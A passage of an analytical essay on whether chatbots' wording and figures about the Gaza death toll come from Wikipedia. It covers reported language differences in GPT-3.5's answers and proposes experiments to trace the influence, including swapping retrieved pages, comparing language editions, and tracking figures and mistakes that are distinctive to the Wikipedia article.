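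This case, too, lacks direct evidence about the toll. Steinert and Kazenwadel found that GPT-3.5 gave fewer deaths in Hebrew than in Arabic, but that difference doesn't provide it, because the model's tolls were too high in both languages where the researchers could compare them with the news. Its Hebrew answers denying that an airstrike had happened support the critics better.

Both complaints can apply to the same answer. For example, the answer "According to the Hamas-run health ministry and the UN, about 74,000 people have died" encourages readers to distrust the count, presents the UN as a second source for it, and omits the independent estimates that suggest it is too low. A test that only scored answers as pro-Israeli or pro-Palestinian would miss at least one of these faults.

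### Tests that could separate the causes

Researchers could start with a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3, and search the data for sentences that name the ministry beside a number. They could then count how many use "Hamas-run" and sort all the sentences by website. Olmo 3's own copy of Wikipedia predates the war, so any Wikipedia text about the toll in its main training mix would have to come from copies on other sites. The search would show what the model could have learned, but not whether those sentences affected its answers. To test that, researchers would have to train two small models, one without the Wikipedia passages, and compare their answers.

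For chatbots that search the web, an easier test would be to swap the page they read. Researchers could give a model the opening of Wikipedia's casualties article, the same text with "Hamas-run" added, and an Associated Press report, and ask the same question each time. If "Hamas-run" appeared in 60% of answers with the altered text and 5% with the original, the page's wording would clearly matter. If it appeared in 30% of both, the phrase would probably come from the model's training. With 100 answers for each page, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 20 percentage points. Changing 74,370 to an invented total would also show whether the model takes the number from the page or from its training.

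This experiment would take few resources and would settle whether a model keeps Wikipedia's wording once it has the page. It would not show how often a chatbot fetches Wikipedia. To measure that, researchers would need to record the pages it retrieves for ordinary questions about the toll, as well as the links it shows.

Comparing language editions is harder. If a chatbot's Hebrew answers resembled the Hebrew Wikipedia, they would probably resemble the Hebrew press too, since the edition's editors read it. Researchers could separate the two by asking in English and supplying the Hebrew, Arabic and English articles in turn. They could also find points on which an edition differs from the newspapers in its language and check which one the model's answers match.

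The ruling of September 2024 allows a before-and-after test of Wikipedia's influence. If Wikipedia affects how models describe the ministry, models that learned from later text should use "Hamas-run" less often with web search off. But news outlets may have dropped the phrase over the same period, so researchers would need a comparison that the ruling did not affect, such as "Hamas-run" before the name of the Government Media Office. Suppose use of the phrase fell from 40% to 20% of answers for the ministry, and from 40% to 30% for the media office. The general trend would account for ten points of the ministry's fall, and Wikipedia could account for at most the other ten. Old copies of articles would make the result less clear, as would any change in how the company trains its models to hedge.

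The most direct evidence would be a figure or a mistake that started on Wikipedia. A correct total could have come from almost anywhere, but the casualties article has several oddities that would be easier to trace:

| In the article | Why it points to Wikipedia | Other possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| 59,496 civilians killed | It is an old estimate of 80% applied to a newer total | The model multiplies the same two numbers |
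| 77,632 people killed | It adds deaths in Gaza, the West Bank and Israel in the article's own way | The model adds the same figures |
| The survey's estimate is "34.7% higher" than the count | The survey paper has the count 34.7% below the estimate | The model misreads the paper in the same way |
| The UN's breakdown changed in May 2024 after "more formal investigations" | The UN had only switched sources | Another site made the same mistake |

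A model that gave 59,496 once could have calculated it by multiplication. If it gave that number repeatedly, with neither the total nor the percentage in the prompt, and also described the survey's estimate as 34.7% higher, Wikipedia or a copy of it would be by far the most likely source.

The first two figures in the table date from October 2026, so they can test only chatbots that search the web or models trained on very recent text. The mistake about May 2024 may have been in the article for longer, which would make it a better test of older models. A short search found no study that traces the figure 59,496 from Wikipedia to a model's answer.
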